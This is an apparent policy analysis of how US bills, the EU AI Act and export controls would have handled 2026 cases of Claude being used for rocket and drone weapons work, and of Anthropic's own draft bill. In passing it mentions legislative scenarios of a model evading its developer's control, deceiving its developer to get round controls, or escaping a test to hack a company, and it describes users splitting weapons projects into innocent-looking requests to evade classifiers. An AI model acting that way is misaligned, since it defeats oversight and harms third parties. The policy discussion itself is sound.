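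The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the war and has said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. In that statement, the military did not specify what the tools did, which matters most for the strike on the school in Minab. Amodei said he did not know whether Claude had played any part in the strike. His answer is consistent with the undisputed evidence in Lin's court that Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests, though it can sound evasive.

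The Pentagon is much better placed to find out. It or its contractors ran the systems, and if they kept the requests and risk scores, investigators could check whether anyone had asked Claude about the school or the buildings around it. If Claude had wrongly described the school as a military site, Anthropic might share some blame, particularly if it knew that Claude made such mistakes and had not told the customer. But the Pentagon cannot easily pass responsibility for a bad strike to its software supplier, because it has insisted that it alone decides how to use the model and that humans make the final decision.

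Anthropic's two exceptions would probably not have prevented the Minab strike. If an officer approved the target, the weapon was not fully autonomous, and neither exception specifies how carefully the officer has to check. Another clause could have required the Pentagon to keep its records of Claude's use and show them to an independent inspector after civilian deaths. This would not have blocked any operation, but the families in Minab might have learned whether Claude was involved.

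## Whether to regulate how models are developed

Better records of how the Pentagon uses Claude would help investigators only after a strike. Several bills in Congress would apply much earlier, requiring AI firms to take certain steps before they offer a model to anyone. Supporters hope to prevent harm that no court could remedy. Opponents reply that users can get much the same code from models outside American jurisdiction.

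### Rules for the maker and rules for the user

A rule on use forbids an act, whatever tools a person uses to do it. A law against building guided rockets without a licence applies equally to an engineer who used Claude and one who used a textbook. A rule on development binds the company that makes the tool, whether or not anyone has misused it. Governments regulate cars in both ways, requiring manufacturers to crash-test a new car before selling it and drivers to obey the speed limit.

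The comparison with crash tests is imperfect because those tests are meant to find faults, and a model that writes good guidance code isn't faulty. Most customers pay for the same coding skill, so a regulator can't simply order the firm to remove it. Most proposals therefore concern measures around the model, such as tests, filters, reports and permission to release it. These duties fall on the firm rather than the user, even when they continue after release.

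### What such rules would have changed in 2026

Anthropic introduced its weapons classifiers only after it had found the misuse. If a law had required AI firms to test their models for weapons work before release, Anthropic might have had the classifiers running before the Yemen cell and the Russian freelancers got far. A testing rule probably couldn't have achieved more than that, because a test result doesn't stop anybody unless the firm acts on it.

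Requiring government approval would add the power to refuse a model. Officials seem unlikely to reject Claude because it can write code to steer a drone, since that would rule out nearly every good coding model. They might more plausibly approve it on condition that the firm checks who is asking for code to steer an aircraft into a vehicle. Even that would require enough competent officials. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that federal control over releases would be only as strong as the capacity of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. A licence required only for the most powerful models might also have missed some of the weapons work, because none of it involved Anthropic's Mythos models.

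Mandatory safeguards would have affected the cases more directly. A law could require a firm to employ investigators, link suspicious sessions and check customers who ask for help with certain narrow kinds of engineering. Such a law might have exposed the Yemen cell sooner, because the cell had split its project into innocent-looking pieces. It would have done little about the Russian procurement manager, whose requests for quotes looked like anyone else's.

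A duty to report incidents could have given intelligence services a lead while the cell was still using Claude, instead of letting Anthropic decide when to report. Officials might sometimes ask a firm to keep an account open so they can watch it. The firm would then be knowingly helping a missile project at the government's request, and any sensible law would have to specify who is responsible for that help.

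Limits on releasing weights would not have affected the Claude accounts, since Claude is a closed model, but they might have affected the small language model the freelancers wanted to run on their drones. An onboard model can't depend on a distant server, so the team probably started from one that anybody can download. Models small enough for a drone have been public for years, though, and nobody can recall them.

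### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, without overriding stronger state laws. None has become law, and one, the SAFE AI Act, is only a discussion draft.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
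|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the firms |
| Condition for release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval | Government safety standards |
| Misuse by users | July version: help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapons | A regulator could weigh it before approving a model | Safety standards could address it, but the liability rule would not |
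| A model's unintended actions | July version: loss of control, and some serious crimes without human oversight | A regulator could weigh them before approving a model | The developer is liable for those that harm third parties |

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would cover a model's unintended actions but not its misuse. If a model broke out of a test and hacked another company, the developer would have to pay. If an engineer asked for rocket guidance code and the model wrote it, the model would have done what its user wanted, and the harm would come later from a rocket that somebody else built and fired. The victims' families would have to rely on the ordinary lawsuits described earlier.

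The bill's other parts could reach further. Government evaluators would test models before firms deployed them, even internally, and the government could write a safety standard about weapons. The bill would also let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow. Such a limit would slow improvement in models' ability to engineer weapons, along with their other engineering abilities.

An emergency power to switch off a model is poorly suited to the 2026 cases. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model for 45 days, and then for 90, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Suspending Claude to stop one rocket cell would cut off millions of customers, when Anthropic can close the cell's accounts instead.

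A bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July would require developers to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk partly because it feared that the company might disable Claude during a battle. Unless Congress exempted military systems, the bill would require an ability that the Pentagon treats as a threat.

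### Conventional weapons fall outside the definitions

Most of the FRONTIER Act's stronger powers depend on the term "catastrophic risk". In the July bill, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), this means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

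1. It gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
2. Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The last two come from the sponsor's summary, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

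If the Yemen cell's rocket had worked and killed 60 people in a market, Claude would have contributed and the death toll would have been high enough under the bill, but a guided rocket with an ordinary explosive is not one of the listed weapons. Claude also acted under human oversight and did not escape anyone's control. The freelancers' swarm comes closer to acting without oversight, since it could have killed people without human approval. But a language model small enough to fly on a drone would almost certainly fall below the bill's threshold for a frontier model, which is 10²⁶ computing operations in training.

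The duty to report incidents has a similar limit. *Congress moves at tech pace* lists three events that trigger the duty even if no harm results: somebody gains unauthorised access to the weights, the model deceives its developer to get round controls, or the developer loses control of the model. A missile team using ordinary accounts would cause none of these events.

A California law already in force has a similar gap. According to the text on CounselStack, its weapons clause covers expert-level assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so a firm could satisfy it without checking for missile code.

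Lawmakers have some reason for this choice. No legitimate customer needs help building a biological weapon, which could kill far more people than a rocket. Conventional weapons are harder to define, and the governments writing the rules buy them in large quantities. But the bills' clearest rules on misuse therefore leave out all six of Anthropic's conventional weapons cases.

A broader definition is possible. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill that lists "weaponization by foreign adversaries" among the risks. That phrase might well cover the Chinese attack-planning suite, and perhaps the freelancers if a court accepted their claims of state backing. The bill's sponsors, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on AI legislation in September 2026, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI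 panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

### How lawmakers reacted

The weapons cases came out during a much larger alarm about AI. Two days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for action. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, while Moran asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, thought Coxon was wrong. The wider alarm helps explain why the bills are mostly about models that escape control or cause mass casualties.

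Republican leaders showed little urgency. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The new bills may benefit when Democrats take control of Congress in January. But Trahan's revised bill has lost the formal support of Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with her, and Maloy is the only Republican backing any of the three new bills.

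Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act quickly, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, so a law signed in early 2027 would mostly apply from the second half of 2028. Meanwhile, Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. An administration can act faster than Congress, but its decisions are also quicker to reverse.

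### The military exclusion in Europe's AI Act

The European Union already regulates how models are developed. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. These duties applied to newer Claude models while the Yemen cell was using Claude, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until August 2026.

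Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act exempts AI systems marketed, deployed or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies whether a ministry or a private contractor runs the system.

Because of the word "exclusively", a general-purpose model stays under the Act even when an army uses it. If a French contractor used one to build a targeting system for the army, the system would fall outside the Act, but the model's maker would keep its duties because it also sells the model to everyone else. If the police later used the same targeting system to follow suspects, the Act would apply to that use. The Yemen cell's work did not free Anthropic from the Act, because one customer's purpose doesn't make Claude an exclusively military product.

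The exclusion has a legal basis, because EU members have kept responsibility for their own national security. The Act's preamble also calls international law the more suitable framework for lethal force, but states have not agreed on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The EU regulates the general release of a model much more closely than the military system an army builds with it.

The Commission's code of practice for AI firms, which Anthropic signed, has a gap like the American one because it doesn't specifically list guided weapons. It lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Firms are also expected to look for other serious risks, so a firm could include guided weapons.

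### Export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not those of open-weight models. The Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, and the US government has since relied mainly on controlling chips. The newest chip rule, in force since 19 November 2026, requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

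Requiring a licence to export model weights would not have changed any of the six cases, because the users sent requests to Claude and received code, while its weights stayed on the servers. An older American rule is more relevant to the Yemen cell, since it forbids Americans to knowingly support missile projects in certain countries, including Yemen. But the cell hid its purpose, so Anthropic could say that it did not know it was supporting such a project.

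In October 2026, China proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not using them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases. Until a final list takes effect, exporters must register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Under these rules, someone whom Claude has refused could still download Kimi K3.

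Chip controls could matter more in the long run, because they affect how good the next open-weight model is. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, the maker of Kimi, expects a year or more between major releases if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. That would be about twice the present gap. Chip controls also apply to unreleased models, which American release rules would not cover. Dario Amodei has warned that the most dangerous model may be one that its makers train in secret and give only to the Chinese army and security services.

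They are also hard to enforce. In early December members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of it. Inspectors can at least count chips, because they are physical objects, but they can't count downloaded models that way.

### Reasons not to leave it to the firms

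On the day Anthropic published its cases, Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, complained that the country was "counting on AI corporations to voluntarily block weapons of mass destruction" (quoted in Common Dreams, *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model*, 2026). Casar was reacting to the biological cases, not to the rocket or the drones. But blocking help with guidance software depends at least as much on companies acting voluntarily, because the bills that regulate help with biological weapons don't cover such software.

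Voluntary limits are fragile partly because an AI firm pays for its classifiers and loses customers whom they wrongly block, while most of the people they protect live far away and buy nothing from the firm. A competitor with looser rules may pick up the lost business, as happened with the biology requests that a reseller sent elsewhere. A legal minimum for every large American firm would make it harder for competitors to do this. A firm can also drop a voluntary rule whenever it likes, as Google did with its weapons pledge.

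Rep. Sara Jacobs said that "No industry gets to police itself" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff compares AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by leaving companies to regulate themselves. Both were discussing AI in general, but their argument is rather stronger for weapons, because people living under a rocket's flight path can't opt out of the risk, whereas a person harmed by a social network is often its customer and can leave.

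A rule on development also works when nobody can arrest the people involved. A classifier in an American data centre can refuse requests from the Russian freelancers or the Yemen cell within a second. Nobody has to prove intent in court first, though this also makes it easier to block innocent people.

Both supporters and opponents of regulation can cite the Yemen cell. Supporters can point out that a company trying to stop weapons work still let some through. Opponents can answer that if a willing company failed, a law requiring it to try would have failed too. Which side is right depends on why Anthropic missed those requests. If it had too few investigators, or started on weapons classifiers too late, a law could have helped. If the requests were indistinguishable from a hobbyist's, more rules would mainly have led the company to catch more hobbyists' requests.

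### When a blocked user switches models

Refusing somebody does less good if they can get similar help elsewhere. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose 100 people try to use closed models for weapons, and each would get one unit of help if nobody stopped them. Controls stop 80. Half of those 80 give up, and the other 40 switch to an open-weight model that is a third as useful. The help that remains is

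(100 − 80) + 80 × ½ × ⅓ ≈ 33 units.

Anyone who counted only the blocked accounts would report that 20 units remained. The controls still make a large difference in this example, because they remove two-thirds of the help.

The result also depends on how useful the open-weight model is. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K3 dropped a load on a stationary mark about 83% as often as Opus 5. If 0.83 replaces one-third and nothing else changes, 53 units remain, so the controls remove less than half. At hitting a parked car, Kimi K3 did only about a fifth as well as Opus 5, which leaves about 28 units. Test scores are a crude measure of help, but they show that the same law could be quite effective against one kind of weapon and much less effective against another.

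The example overstates the effect of the controls by treating all 100 people as equally dangerous, although those who get past a classifier are probably better engineers than those who don't. But it also leaves out some of the controls' effect, because switching takes time and a team may lose the work it had built around Claude.

Anthropic expects open-weight models to catch up and warns that "the gap should not be mistaken for safety". If they caught up completely, 60 units would remain in the example. Congress could also restrict Meta's open-weight releases, but it could hardly restrict Moonshot's, and American hospitals or universities that want to run a model privately would then have more reason to choose a Chinese one. An agreement between the United States and China to prohibit the same releases in both countries would work better, but China's draft export rules deliberately exempt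 open-source technology.

Controls on closed models still have some value, but that value falls as free models improve, so a law that takes 18 months to come into force may be less useful by then. This is also a reason to fund defences that don't depend on which model an engineer used, such as export checks on rocket motors. Anthropic asks policymakers to consider how to make society more resilient and to equip law enforcement, but it offers few details.

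### Innovation and the advantage to big firms

Because the skills are dual use, every extra check also affects honest engineers. A start-up making rescue drones might wait a week for someone to review its account. It can also switch to Kimi K3, in which case an American firm loses a customer and no one is safer.

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the US government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI because it fears this would discourage development. The July bill's sponsors tried to address this concern. Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, stressed that the bill would regulate only a handful of companies and leave start-ups alone (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

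Overlapping laws are a separate problem. California, New York and Illinois have enacted frontier AI laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of rules is costly, confusing and self-defeating, and wants a single federal law to replace the state ones. The newest bills would instead let states be stricter. This gives firms less certainty, but California could still add guided weapons to its own definition if the federal one were weak.

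Critics of regulation often say that it protects large companies, which can afford lawyers and auditors. The July FRONTIER Act is a poor example of this, because its annual audits would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, and such firms can pay for an audit. Its heaviest duties would fall on about five companies. Safeguards against weapons work could favour large firms more, because a company with a thousand customers needs much the same threat investigators as one with a million. Restrictions on open weights would help large firms most, because they would limit competition from free models.

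### Anthropic's own bill

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A spokesperson told Politico that the draft reflected proposals the company had been making since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

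Anthropic's draft would not have let the government block a model over the kind of weapons work described in the cases the company had published only five weeks earlier. That omission is understandable, since blocking a whole coding model over guidance software would be extreme. But the draft also left out chemical and nuclear weapons, which the July FRONTIER Act covered.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, thought the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The draft would require outside evaluators but let them certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking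 the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

Hashim thinks Anthropic put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety. A more sympathetic explanation is that, after its dispute with the Pentagon, the company has good reason to want a judge between itself and an angry official. This justifies the court hearing, but it doesn't explain why evaluators should certify themselves or why the draft would have stopped states from suspending a dangerous model.

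After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and the company promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

Anthropic's other requests also fit its commercial interests. Controls on chips slow down Chinese competitors, whose models are often free to download. Research into making open-weight models safer would put demands on those same competitors, while a law requiring classifiers would cost Anthropic little because it already runs them. A policy that benefits Anthropic can still be a good one, and chip controls are among the few measures that might affect a model the Chinese army never releases. But lawmakers should also get supporting evidence from somebody else. Anthropic designed, ran and scored the drone tests that show how close Kimi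 K3 has come to Claude, and a government laboratory could repeat them at modest cost.
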